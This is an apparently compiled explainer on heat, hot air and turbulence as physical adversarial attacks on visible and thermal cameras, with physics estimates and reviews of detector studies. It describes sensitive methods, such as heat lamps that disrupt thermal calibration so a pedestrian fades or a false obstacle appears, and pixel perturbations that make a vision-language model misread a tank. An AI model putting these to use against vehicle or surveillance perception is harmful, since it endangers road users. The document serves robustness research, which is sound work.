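# Heat and airflow as physical adversarial attacks on cameras and other sensors

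## How can heat or moving air change what a camera records?

A physical adversarial attack on machine vision changes the scene in front of a camera so that the software processing the images misreads it. The best-known attacks use printed patterns, such as stickers on a road sign or a coloured board held in front of the body. An attacker can also use heat. Hot air bends the light that passes through it, a warm or cold surface changes what a heat-sensing camera measures, and a strong heat source can disrupt the corrections that such a camera applies to its own images. This matters in practice because vehicle makers have begun to fit thermal cameras for driving at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, in *The Heat is On*, name Zoox and Nuro among them.

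### Adversarial perturbations and printed patches

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to make the model make a mistake. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered the pixels of a photograph of a military tank so slightly that a person cannot tell the two versions apart. Granite-Vision, a small vision-language model (a model that relates images to text), described the original as a military tank and the altered copy as an ambulance. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the researchers adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the tank's list closer to that of a different image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such an altered input an adversarial example, and calls an attempt to use one against a working model an evasion attack.

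Altering stored pixels requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, but using a printed patch does not. The patch is a pattern, optimised against a model, that the attacker places in the scene or on an object. It need not be invisible, so its colours can be as strong as the printer allows. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes an early patch that made image classifiers classify a picture as a toaster whatever else was in it.

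A pattern designed on a computer has to keep working after it is printed and photographed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, trace the losses to these two steps. Printing removes fine detail and shifts colours. Photographing the pattern then adds the effects of light, weather, blur, angle and distance. At twice the distance a patch fills a quarter as many pixels, and from the side it shrinks to a sliver. Designers try to compensate by optimising a pattern over many simulated rotations, sizes and brightness levels at once, but this helps only up to a point. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, rebuilt real places as three-dimensional computer models and viewed the same fixed patch from many positions. A patch that worked from the view it was made for often failed outside a narrow range of other views. Yuan and Zhang also photographed real patches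 in seven scenes, and found that the usual shortcut of pasting a patch flat onto an image can predict high success at close, slanting views where the real patch almost never worked. Attacking aerial cameras is harder still, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), because distance, scale and viewpoint all vary more.

### How the two kinds of camera form an image

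A visible-light camera is an ordinary colour camera. Its lens gathers light, most of it from the sun, a street lamp or headlights and reflected off surfaces, and an array of photodiodes turns that light into electrical signals. A surface's appearance in the image depends on its colour and the light that falls on it, so the camera records nothing useful in complete darkness.

A thermal camera needs no outside light because it records the infrared radiation that every surface gives off because of its own heat. It usually records wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, about 15 to 25 times the wavelength of green light. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so manufacturers make the lenses from materials such as germanium. Behind the lens, an array of tiny elements called bolometers responds to small differences in heat. The resulting picture has a single channel, in which brightness represents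 warmth. The orange and purple in many thermal pictures come from a palette that software adds afterwards.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe two processing steps that also distinguish thermal cameras. The first is recalibration, which the camera usually performs every two to five minutes because its pixels drift as the sensor's temperature changes. The second is equalization, which spreads out the brightness values because most of a scene tends to lie within a narrow band of temperatures. This makes a person stand out from a wall that is only slightly cooler.

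How strongly a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its emissivity, the ratio of its radiation to that of an ideal radiator at the same temperature. In its simplest form, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power radiated per unit area as εσT⁴, where ε is the emissivity, σ is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. Materials that look alike can differ widely in emissivity. *MEC-Patch* (2026) gives the example of dark-coated aluminium and ceramic, which look similar but have opposite infrared signatures.

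That law does not include colour, so printed colours barely register in a thermal image. Red and blue ink on one sheet of paper have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so a thermal camera records even an elaborate print as an almost even grey. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes visible-light attacks as ineffective against thermal sensors, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) adds that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce the textures those attacks rely on. Thermal attacks have a similar problem with visible-light cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to combine two materials to target both cameras: printed fabric for the visible pattern and aluminium film for the thermal one.

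Sunlight is the exception. Dark ink absorbs more of it than light ink and grows warmer, and Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used this to make a single printed board that shows a pattern to both cameras. They model the surface temperature as

T = (αG/εσ + T_air⁴)^¼

where G is the strength of the sunlight and α the share of it that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. The formula leaves out the heat that the surrounding air carries away, so it overstates the contrast on a windy day. It also has a plain consequence for the night. With no sun, G is zero, α drops out, and every colour settles at the temperature of the air. The exception therefore lapses in the very hours when thermal cameras are most useful.

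### Three routes from heat to a wrong image

Wei and colleagues sort physical attacks by whether the attacker acts on the object, the camera, or the space between them. Heat can affect all three.

Heat in the air between a scene and a camera bends the light travelling to the lens. The refractive index of air, a measure of how much air slows light, falls slightly as temperature rises, so a ray that passes from cool air into warm air at a slant changes direction a little. Above a hot road or an exhaust pipe, warm and cool pockets mix, and neighbouring rays bend by different amounts that change from moment to moment. A camera records this as heat haze, in which edges waver, fine detail blurs, and parts of the picture shift. The shifts are small over short paths and grow with distance. The usual measure of how strongly the refractive index fluctuates along a path is the turbulence strength, Cn².

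Both kinds of camera are vulnerable to this effect. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) call turbulence a well-known degradation in long-range thermal imaging, which earlier researchers tried to correct rather than use as an attack. Turbulence is the only one of the three routes that needs heated or moving air, and that air must lie between the object and the lens. A steady breeze of even temperature barely changes the picture, because unevenness in the air is what bends the light.

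An attacker can change the infrared radiation leaving an object by warming or cooling part of its surface, or by covering part of it with a material of different emissivity. Researchers have tried boards of small bulbs, hot and cold pads under clothing, and metal film. Only a thermal camera registers this change. A visible-light camera may well record the bulbs or the film, but as ordinary objects with a colour and a shape.

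An attacker can use strong heat to disrupt a thermal camera's image processing without touching the device. Bhupathiraju and colleagues placed heat lamps in view of thermal cameras and found that the lamps could disrupt equalization and calibration, making a pedestrian elsewhere in the image fade or a false obstacle appear. This route also applies only to thermal cameras. A visible-light camera generally needs calibration only when its configuration is set or changed, so it has no comparable cycle to disrupt.

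In their survey of heat-related attacks on vehicles, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) make the same distinction between tampering with the thermal scene and tampering with the camera's processing. The distinction matters because the two need different remedies. Better processing inside the camera can counter a lamp that upsets equalization, but not a warm silhouette that the camera has measured correctly.

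One heat source can affect a camera in more than one way. A hot plate under the line of sight stirs the air above it, and if the plate is in view of a thermal camera, it also adds a bright object to the scene and may disturb equalization. If the only reported result of an outdoor trial is that detection fell when the heat was on, it remains unclear which of these effects caused the drop.

### Natural haze, deliberate nuisance and optimised attack

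Heat shimmer over a runway is natural degradation, which engineers try to build systems to tolerate. Someone who lights a burner in front of a camera to try to spoil the picture causes a random disturbance deliberately, but without any knowledge of the model. An adversarial perturbation in the strict sense also requires a search for the particular form of the disturbance that makes a given model err.

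Simulated rain gives an idea of how much that search can add. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) used software to put blurred drops on images and measured a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was 97% with drops in random positions, 76% with suboptimal positions, and 40% with the positions the search finally selected. Each figure comes from a single illustrative arrangement, so the exact gaps are not very reliable, but the order of the three is what theory would predict.

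*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why a disturbance that looks weak can have a large effect once someone has fitted it to a model. The basic operation in a neural network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights and can change each input by at most ε can choose the signs of the changes so that they all push the sum the same way. The sum then moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect grows only with the square root of n. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of similar size the chosen change moves the sum nearly 400 times as far as a typical random change of equal strength. A full network is not a single sum, and nobody can set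 hot air pixel by pixel, so this figure does not apply directly to haze.

Results in the same paper suggest that a network that tolerates natural haze may still be vulnerable to attack. A network trained to read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on randomly disturbed digits left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial images cut it to 17.9%.

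Optimised attacks are not necessarily the most dangerous in practice. Bhupathiraju and colleagues needed no optimised pattern for their heat lamps, and they created false obstacles with simple shapes such as a human outline. By the strict definition, this is a deliberate attack without an adversarial perturbation. NIST reports something similar in the detection of fraudulent web pages, where real attackers evaded an image classifier by cropping, masking or blurring, without optimisation.

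### How researchers test and score an attack

Researchers can test an attack digitally, by using software to add the perturbation to stored images, or physically, by creating the disturbance in the world and recording it with a real camera. Results for the same design can differ considerably between the two. Zhu and colleagues' clothing had an average success rate of 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% in physical ones. The gap could be wider for disturbances of air, because a stream of hot air doesn't reproduce a chosen pattern as well as a printer does.

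An attacker with full access to a model can optimise an attack against it directly. Without that access, the attacker can optimise against a surrogate model that they do control, then try the result on the target. This often works to some degree, because models trained for similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Su and colleagues, for instance, optimised their airflow-like pattern on one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and then applied it to other models.

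The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, but studies define that effect differently. Su and colleagues count any change in the model's top choice of scene type, whether or not that choice was right to begin with. Zhu and colleagues count pedestrians that the detector misses, and Long and colleagues count the fall in the number of detected objects. Even the last two are not quite comparable. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and the clothing study ignored everything below 0.6 while the printed-board study set the limit at 0.5, so an object reported at 0.55 would count as missed in the first study and detected in the second. The definition alone can change the success rate greatly. In the tank-and-ambulance study, attacks of the same strength on one model, Phi-3.5-Vision, succeeded 2% of the time when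 the model had to give a description that the attacker had chosen, and 93% of the time when any wrong description would do.

Studies of object detectors often report mean average precision instead, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects and draws boxes around them. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the object's true box enough, often by at least half of the area that the two cover together. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall for one class of object, and mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all classes. The score falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that are not there, or draws its boxes badly, so a 50% drop does not mean that the detector missed half the pedestrians.

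## How far can hot air bend an image?

Hot air between a camera and its target can shift parts of the image by from a few hundredths of a pixel to several pixels. The size of the shift depends mostly on the lens, the length of the path through the air, and where along the line of sight the hot air lies, and less on temperature.

### From warm air to a bent ray

Air expands as it warms, so the same volume holds less of it. At sea-level pressure a cubic metre of dry air weighs about 1.20 kg at 20 °C and 0.95 kg at 100 °C. The refractive index falls in step with the density, as the Gladstone–Dale relation states:

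n − 1 = Gρ

Here n is the refractive index, ρ is the density, and G is a constant that depends on the composition of the gas and the wavelength of the light, according to *Unified Deflection Estimation and Error Analysis for Background-Oriented Schlieren* (2026). *Event-based Background-Oriented Schlieren* (2023) gives G for air as 2.23 × 10⁻⁴ m³/kg, so air at 20 °C has an index of about 1.00027. Since a vacuum has an index of exactly 1, heating this air can lower its index by at most 0.00027.

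If one side of a beam runs through warmer air than the other, the warm side gets slightly ahead and the beam swings towards the cool side. Yuan, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time 3D Simulation of Heat-Induced Air Turbulence*, compute this for simulated plumes with the standard ray equation:

d(nω)/ds = ∇n

In this equation s is the distance along the ray, ω is the ray's direction, and ∇n is the gradient of the index, meaning how steeply it changes and which way. Only the part of the gradient at right angles to the ray turns it. Because the index of air stays so close to 1 and the angles are tiny, the total turn is simply the sideways gradient added up along the path. For a plume of depth Z whose index changes by Δn across an edge of width w, this gives

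ε ≈ Z Δn / w

where ε is the angle in radians.

### A worked example

For a plume of air at 100 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, the densities above give Δn = 2.23 × 10⁻⁴ × (1.204 − 0.946), or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the plume is 0.2 m deep along the line of sight and the temperature changes across an edge 5 cm wide, a ray through that edge turns by 0.2 × 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.05, which is 0.23 milliradians, or about 1/75 of a degree.

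The lens determines how many pixels this shift covers. Near the centre of an image W pixels wide, one radian corresponds to (W/2)/tan(θ/2) pixels, where θ is the camera's field of view. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° view has about 1,660 pixels per radian, so the plume shifts the picture by 0.38 pixels. With a telephoto lens and a 5° view, the same sensor has about 22,000 pixels per radian and the shift is 5.1 pixels. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels, and one 640 pixels wide with a 60° view would record a shift of 0.13 pixels.

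These figures assume a distant target, a plume close to the lens, and a ray that crosses one clean edge. A real plume has two edges, one on each side, that bend light in opposite directions, and a turbulent plume contains many small edges whose effects partly cancel. However, an edge 1 cm wide would bend light five times as far as one 5 cm wide. Raising the temperature helps less than sharpening the edge, because air density falls more slowly as temperature rises. Air at 300 °C is 3.5 times as far above the surrounding temperature as air at 100 °C, but its refractive index differs from that of the surrounding air by only 2.3 times as much.

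Light can turn much more when it skims along a hot surface, because it travels a long way through the gradient. This is how a mirage forms on a road. If the air touching the road is at 50 °C and the air above it is at 30 °C, their refractive indices differ by Δn ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. By Snell's law, a ray turns back upwards if it meets the warm layer at less than √(2Δn) radians from horizontal, about a third of a degree. A camera 1.5 m above the road would see the mirage begin roughly 260 m ahead, where an image of the sky replaces the road surface. The light forming that image has turned by up to 11 milliradians, about 50 times as much as in the plume. However, the effect occupies only a thin strip below the horizon and needs a long, flat, hot surface.

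### Why the position of the hot air matters

To find the shift for a target at a finite distance, it helps to follow the line of sight outwards from the lens. It runs straight for a distance a until it reaches the plume, turns by ε, and continues for the remaining D − a to the target. There it lands ε(D − a) away from the point it would otherwise have reached. From the camera, that error spans an angle of

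ε (D − a)/D

A plume therefore distorts the image most when it is right in front of the lens, and almost not at all when it touches the target. *Pocket Schlieren* (2024) uses the same geometry to make air currents visible with a smartphone. The phone photographs a patterned background through the moving air, and software measures how far each part of the pattern has shifted. This technique, background-oriented schlieren, dates from around 2000. *Density Field Reconstruction of an Overexpanded Supersonic Jet using Tomographic Background-Oriented Schlieren* (2023) recommends placing the flow close to the camera and far from the background to get the strongest signal.

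For a target 20 m away, the plume in the worked example would produce these shifts:

| Distance from camera to plume | Shift with a 60° view | Shift with a 5° view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.36 pixels | 4.8 pixels |
| 10 m | 0.19 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 19 m | 0.02 pixels | 0.25 pixels |

A plume distorts shapes most when it is halfway between the camera and the object, although a plume closer to the camera shifts the image further. The distortion depends on both the size of the shift and the distance over which it changes. It is proportional to a(D − a)/D, where a is the distance from the camera to the plume and D is the distance from the camera to the object. At 1 m, the 5 cm edge of the plume spans more than half the view of a 5° lens, so most of the picture shifts together and shapes survive. At 19 m, the same edge covers only about 60 pixels, and neighbouring parts of the picture move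 by different amounts, but these movements are small. In this example, a plume at 10 m stretches or squeezes the picture locally by about 2.3%, compared with about 0.4% at either 1 m or 19 m. These percentages are the same for any lens.

For *Distortion of DIC Measurements from Heat Waves* (2016), Jones, Reu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories placed a hot plate at various positions between their cameras and a stationary speckled surface. The plate's position strongly affected the size of the false movement they measured and how finely that movement varied across the picture. The distortion also changed with the lens's focal length and distance from the surface.

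### Measurements over a few metres or less

Digital image correlation (DIC) measures how a material moves or stretches. Engineers spray speckles on the surface, photograph it repeatedly, and use software to track the speckles. The method can detect movements of about a hundredth of a pixel, so the engineers who use it have measured heat haze more carefully than most. *Distortion of Digital Image Correlation (DIC) Displacements and Strains from Heat Waves* reports that heat from lamps, ovens, sunlight and even the cameras themselves can disturb a measurement.

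*Eliminating air refraction issues in DIC by conducting experiments in vacuum*, by Reu and Jones, gives the clearest evidence that the air is responsible. They placed two cameras with 35 mm lenses in a large vacuum chamber, along with a stationary target directly above a 60 °C hot plate. At normal air pressure, the target appeared to move by 0.046 pixels. After they pumped out nearly all the air, the apparent movement fell to 0.0032 pixels, with the plate still in place. Removing the air would not have eliminated an effect caused by vibration or the plate's own glow.

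*A Correction Method for Heat Wave Distortion in Digital Image Correlation Measurements* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger effect from a hotter plate. A camera with a 29.3 mm lens viewed a speckled metal disc across a plate at 300 °C, which stood nearer to the disc than to the camera. At the centre of the tracked region, the speckles appeared on average about 0.05 pixels from their true position and moved around that average by up to 0.2 pixels. Without heat, the error stayed below 0.005 pixels. Averaging many frames does not recover the true position exactly, because the plume has a lasting average shape that produces a steady shift.

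Heat from ordinary lighting can also distort an image, though on a smaller scale. In Tech Briefs' *Image warping caused by heat induced turbulence*, two engineers at the camera maker Chromasens report that heat from an inspection lamp running at full current shifted the image by less than 0.15 pixels. Each pixel covered 5 micrometres of the target, so the shift was less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A smooth stream of air from a fan made the distortion too small to detect.

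One published estimate looks much larger than the other results because it was converted to pixels at the wrong scale. Dastidar, Ayadi and Lacrampe (2023), in *Experimental quantification of heat haze errors in stereo-DIC displacements*, photographed a speckled plate through the open window of a chamber heated to between 105 and 120 °C. Before presenting their measurements, they calculated an expected error of 10.6 to 12.6 pixels by dividing a plausible shift of 58 to 69 micrometres at the plate by the size of a pixel on the camera's sensor, 5.5 micrometres. But the lens made the plate's image much smaller than the plate, so each millimetre of the plate covered only 11.15 pixels. At that scale the expected shift is 0.65 to 0.77 pixels, in line with the other results.

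The stretching is small in such experiments too. In *Fusion-Restoration Image Processing Algorithm to Improve the High-Temperature Deformation Measurement* (2026), heat haze made an unstretched object appear to stretch by 232 parts per million, which is less than a quarter of a pixel across 1,000 pixels. An error of this size matters to an engineer testing a turbine blade, but a driver would not notice it.

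All of these set-ups had short working distances, and several had the heat close to the target, where it shifts the image least. They confirm the mechanism and the sub-pixel scale of the shift for nearby objects, but they do not set an upper limit for a telephoto lens aimed past a heat source at something far away.

### Long paths: turbulence strength, tilt and blur

Over hundreds of metres, light crosses countless warm and cool pockets, and nobody can list them all. Researchers describe them statistically instead. Chan and Chimitt (2024), in *Computational Imaging through Atmospheric Turbulence*, define the turbulence strength Cn² through the difference in refractive index between two points a distance r apart. On average, the square of that difference is

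Cn² r^(2/3)

for separations between the smallest and largest eddies in the air. Chan and Chimitt give a typical range for paths near the ground of 10⁻¹⁷ m^(−2/3) in weak turbulence to 10⁻¹³ in strong turbulence. It is usually stronger by day than at night.

Even at the strong end, with a Cn² of 10⁻¹³, two points 10 cm apart typically differ in refractive index by only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a temperature difference of about 0.16 °C. The plume in the worked example had a difference nearly 400 times as large. Natural heat haze becomes visible because light travels a long path through it and the lens magnifies the distortion.

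Hot air distorts an image in two main ways, known as tilt and blur. Du, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GSTurb*, define tilt as the displacement of pixels, which makes edges waver. Blur spreads a point of light into a patch. In a narrow view the blur may be much the same everywhere, but across a wide view it varies, so one word on a distant sign can be readable while the next is not. Mao, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022), in *Single Frame Atmospheric Turbulence Mitigation*, approximate the distortion as tilt followed by blur, with some noise added. They describe this as a mathematical convenience, since tilt and blur are intertwined in real air. Brightness also flickers a little.

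Each stretch of air adds its own random tilt, and random tilts partly cancel. The typical total therefore grows with the square root of the distance, so a path four times as long doubles it. Chan and Chimitt's equations for light from a point on the target lead to a typical tilt σ along one axis of roughly

σ² ≈ 1.09 Cn² L d^(−1/3)

where L is the length of the path and d is the diameter of the lens opening. For 500 m of strong turbulence and a 5 cm opening, σ is 12 microradians. In an image 1,920 pixels wide this is 0.02 pixels for a 60° view, 0.27 pixels for a 5° view and 1.3 pixels for a 1° view. Individual swings can be two or three times larger. Even so, one small plume at 100 °C near the lens turns light almost 20 times as far as half a kilometre of strong natural turbulence typically does.

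Over long paths, air near the camera also affects the image more than air near the target. In Chan and Chimitt's treatment, each stretch of air contributes in proportion to ((L − z)/L)^(5/3), where z is its distance from the camera and L is the distance from the camera to the target. Air halfway to the target counts for about 31% as much as the same air at the lens, and air nine-tenths of the way there counts for about 2%.

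Blur depends on the width of the lens relative to the Fried parameter, r₀, which is roughly the lens width above which the air limits sharpness more than the lens does. Longer paths and stronger turbulence make r₀ smaller. In one of Chan and Chimitt's examples, light travels 7 km through fairly weak turbulence with a Cn² of 10⁻¹⁵, and r₀ is 4.8 cm. The smallest spot a 20 cm telescope can produce through that air is about 4.3 times as wide as in still air. A small camera with an opening of a few millimetres would lose almost no sharpness, because its own optics already limit sharpness more than the air does, so tilt is the main problem for cameras of that size.

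### Making strong turbulence in a laboratory

Researchers who need controlled distortion shorten the path and add heat. In *High-speed Imaging through Turbulence with Event-based Light Fields*, Huang, Burner and colleagues (2026) looked through an 800 mm telephoto lens at a screen 9.14 m away. They placed 36 small candles and a 1,500-watt heater in the first part of the path, with the nearest candles 6 cm from the lens. In the images, a grid of dots on the screen wandered visibly, and the dots grew to as much as about twice their size. From the blur, the team estimated an r₀ of 12 mm and a Cn² of 3.2 × 10⁻¹².

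That Cn² is 32 times the strong end of the natural range. The estimate treats the turbulence as uniform over all 9.14 m, but the heat was concentrated near the lens, so the air there must have been even more turbulent. Since r₀ depends on turbulence strength multiplied by distance, the candles and heater blurred the image about as much as 290 m of strong outdoor turbulence would. The lens was an extreme choice, though, and a car's camera looking through the same air would have recorded far smaller shifts in pixels.

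Other teams have built chambers of heated air to collect images for testing software that removes turbulence distortion. Mao and colleagues heated the air along the imaging path, then switched the heat off to photograph the same scenes undistorted. *Diffeomorphic Template Registration for Atmospheric Turbulence Mitigation* (2024) reports that the screen in these recordings was 20 m from the camera. The chamber in *EGTM* (2025) stood 15 m from the target and produced temperature differences of 20 to 60 °C. With this much distance behind the heated air, a small change in the light's angle can become a noticeable shift in the image, but the images are less representative of heat at the target itself, such as hot air rising around a parked vehicle.

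Jet engines produce far stronger turbulence than any of these set-ups. In *Laser beam propagation through a jet aircraft engine's exhaust*, Sirazetdinov, Starikov and Titterton (2001) sent laser beams across an exhaust plume close to the nozzle and found a Cn² of about 10⁻⁹. One metre of this turbulence is equivalent, in strength multiplied by distance, to 10 km of strong natural turbulence. The beam spread about twice as much when it crossed the plume at 10° as when it crossed at a right angle, which is consistent with its longer path through the exhaust. Hot roads and deserts are more everyday sources of haze, which is most noticeable there close to the ground (*Deep Learning Techniques for Atmospheric Turbulence Removal*, 2024).

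### How fast the pattern changes

Exposure time determines whether a frame shows wavy edges or a blur. If the exposure is much shorter than the time the pattern of hot air takes to change, the frame records a single distortion and edges look wavy, whereas during a much longer exposure the image moves and blurs.

In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a dot's displacement was no longer related to its earlier value after 83 milliseconds. The lamp in the Chromasens measurement produced slower changes, with patches 10 to 30 mm across that shifted together and lasted 200 to 800 milliseconds. The difference is plausible, since a heater and dozens of flames stir the air more vigorously than a lamp. Wind also speeds up the changes by carrying pockets of air across the view.

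A camera in daylight usually exposes each frame for a few milliseconds or less, so it captures either pattern without blurring it. The bolometers in a thermal camera respond more slowly, typically in about 10 milliseconds, but that is still fast enough. At 30 frames per second, Huang and colleagues' pattern would last for two or three frames and the lamp's for 6 to 24. Software that processes frames individually therefore receives a slightly different distorted picture each time, though this does not establish that the distortion is enough to mislead an object detector.

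The pattern also varies over short distances. Huang and colleagues split the light from one lens, about 7 cm across, into nine views. The same dot moved in largely unrelated ways across the views, because the light for each view passed through a different column of air. Within one view, nearby dots moved together more than distant ones did, but even their movements were only weakly correlated. Someone who wanted a particular distortion would need to control the air on a scale of centimetres and renew the pattern many times a second.

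### Does a thermal camera see the hot air itself?

Clean air, even when hot, almost never emits or absorbs enough infrared to show up on a thermal camera. Yuan and colleagues assume, for rendering images, that clear air neither absorbs nor emits light, and this is nearly true at 8 to 14 micrometres. Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99% of dry air, and their symmetrical molecules hardly interact with infrared at these wavelengths. Water vapour and carbon dioxide do absorb infrared, but their strongest bands lie mostly outside this range, which is one reason thermal cameras use it. A gas that absorbs little at a given wavelength also emits little there, however hot it is.

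For a rough estimate, suppose a kilometre of moderately humid air absorbs a fifth of the radiation in this range. A plume 0.2 m deep would then absorb about 0.0045% of it and have an equally low emissivity. At 100 °C, the plume would make a 20 °C wall behind it look about 0.005 °C warmer. Common thermal cameras can distinguish differences of around 0.05 °C. Even if very humid air absorbed half the radiation over a kilometre, the plume would add only about 0.015 °C.

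A thermal camera can still record the bending of light from objects behind hot air. *Physical prior guided cooperative learning framework for joint turbulence degradation estimation* (2024) uses real recordings of turbulence from a thermal camera with a 100 mm telephoto lens. Tilt is nearly the same at these wavelengths as in visible light, because the refractive index of air changes little between the two. Blur from turbulence is much weaker. By Chan and Chimitt's formula, r₀ grows with wavelength to the power 6/5, so it is about 34 times as large at 10 micrometres as in green light. In their example, this would increase r₀ from 4.8 cm to about 1.6 m, far wider than any ordinary thermal lens. The distortion would be invisible against a wall of perfectly even temperature, because shifting parts of a uniform image does not change it.

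Exhaust contains much more carbon dioxide and water vapour than ordinary air, and often soot. The two gases radiate mainly outside the 8 to 14 micrometre band that ordinary thermal cameras detect. Carbon dioxide radiates most strongly near 4.3 and 15 micrometres, so a camera built for 3 to 5 micrometres can show an exhaust plume much more clearly than an ordinary one. Soot is solid and radiates across the whole infrared range, so a thick, hot, sooty plume can appear in an ordinary thermal image as a faint bright cloud next to a much brighter exhaust pipe.

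Pure water vapour is invisible to the eye and nearly transparent to a thermal camera over short distances. The white cloud of steam above a kettle or a street vent consists of liquid droplets, which absorb and emit strongly at 8 to 14 micrometres. A dense cloud therefore shows up at roughly its own temperature and can cover whatever is behind it. If a detector loses a pedestrian behind such a cloud, the cloud probably blocked the view, and refraction may have had little to do with it.

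Hot air also warms the surfaces it touches, so a heater blowing across a wall leaves a warm patch that shows up clearly on a thermal camera. The patch fades over seconds or minutes after the heater stops, while the shimmer disappears as soon as the air has mixed.

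## Does shimmering air mislead detectors, and can it be steered?

Simulated turbulence makes object detectors miss many objects, especially small ones, but several of the simulations distort the image far more than real air would. Computer-optimised warps can mislead a model with much smaller shifts. Hot air is hard to shape into a chosen warp, so an attacker who heats it can mostly just make errors more frequent.

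### Ships seen through simulated air

Sánchez-de-Miguel, Mercado-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation*, tested how turbulence affects ship detection from orbit. They trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv8 and RetinaNet, on 794 Google Earth images. They then used software to distort images as if a satellite 617 km up, with a lens 1.1 m wide, had taken them through turbulent air. They measured recall, the share of real ships that the detector found. The scintillation index in the table measures how much the light's brightness fluctuates.

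| Simulated turbulence | Scintillation index | YOLOv8 recall | RetinaNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.4% | 77.1% |
| Very weak | 0.05 | 61.2% | 76.8% |
| Weak to moderate | 0.21 | 59.6% | 75.9% |
| Moderate to strong | 0.85 | 38.3% | 68.8% |

YOLOv8 found more ships than RetinaNet in clear air but fewer in every turbulent condition. These figures measure recall, which does not count false alarms, so RetinaNet may also have reported more ships that were not there.

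The first drop in YOLOv8's recall is suspiciously large. By the tilt formula for long paths, the weakest setting moves points in the image by only about a fifth of a pixel, and the strongest by about nine-tenths. A fifth of a pixel seems too small a shift to make a detector lose a third of its ships. Quadrupling the scintillation index from there lowered recall by less than two more percentage points. Some of the initial loss may therefore come from softening that the simulator adds at any setting.

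The study also suggests that someone on the ground could barely affect a satellite image by heating the air. Raising the turbulence at sea level about a hundredfold, from 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m^(−2/3), changed the simulator's average for the whole path by less than 2%. Most of the path lies far above the warm air, and air close to the target has little effect on the picture.

### Thermal detectors and training on turbulent images

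Two older studies applied simulated turbulence to thermal images taken from vehicles. Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz (2022), in *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models*, used 9,711 images from a camera with a width of 640 pixels and a 45° field of view. They blurred each image slightly and shifted its pixels by a smooth random field, at four strengths. Their equations imply average shifts of about 1.8, 3.5, 7.1 and 10.6 pixels. They then ran three detectors on the images to find cars and people.

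The mildest warp, which shifted pixels by 1.8 pixels, had little effect on detection. One detector, VfNet, had a mean average precision of 0.524 on undistorted images and 0.510 with this warp, but 0.475, 0.367 and 0.230 at the three higher strengths. Scores dropped most for small objects. At the highest strength, VfNet's score fell from 0.411 to 0.121 for objects under 32 pixels square, but only from 0.768 to 0.611 for those over 96 pixels square.

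These scores overstate the number of missed objects because they average over strict and lenient tests of how well each box fits. With shifts of 7.1 pixels, VfNet lost 30% of its averaged score but only 21% of its score on a lenient test, which required a box to overlap the true one by half. A warp can also move a small pedestrian several pixels away from the box drawn on the undistorted picture, so some correct detections may count as errors.

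The four strengths that Uzun and colleagues considered realistic are much too high for this camera. A shift of 1.8 pixels corresponds to about 2.3 milliradians, which is ten times the deflection from the 100 °C plume in the earlier worked example and well over a hundred times the typical tilt from 500 m of strong natural turbulence. That plume, close to the lens, would shift this camera's image by about 0.18 pixels. Since ten times that shift lowered VfNet's score by only 0.014, a single plume would probably have almost no effect on a wide-angle thermal camera. The higher strengths are more relevant to telephoto lenses, for which the same plume can shift the image by several pixels.

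Training on warped images improved all three detectors' scores at every distortion strength. At the highest strength, it raised VfNet's score from 0.230 to 0.389. All three also improved slightly on undistorted images.

A follow-up tested whether this benefit depends on the simulator. Uzun and Akagündüz (2024), in *How to Augment for Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection*, trained three newer detectors with images from the random-warp simulator, then tested them with that simulator and two others. The second, called Zernike-based, draws random distortions of the light wave from the statistics of turbulence. The third, phase-to-space or P2S, uses a small neural network to turn such distortions into blur quickly. YOLOv8-x, the largest version of YOLOv8, had these mean average precision scores:

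| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with warped images |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| Random warp | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| Zernike-based | 0.366 | 0.412 |
| P2S | 0.230 | 0.248 |

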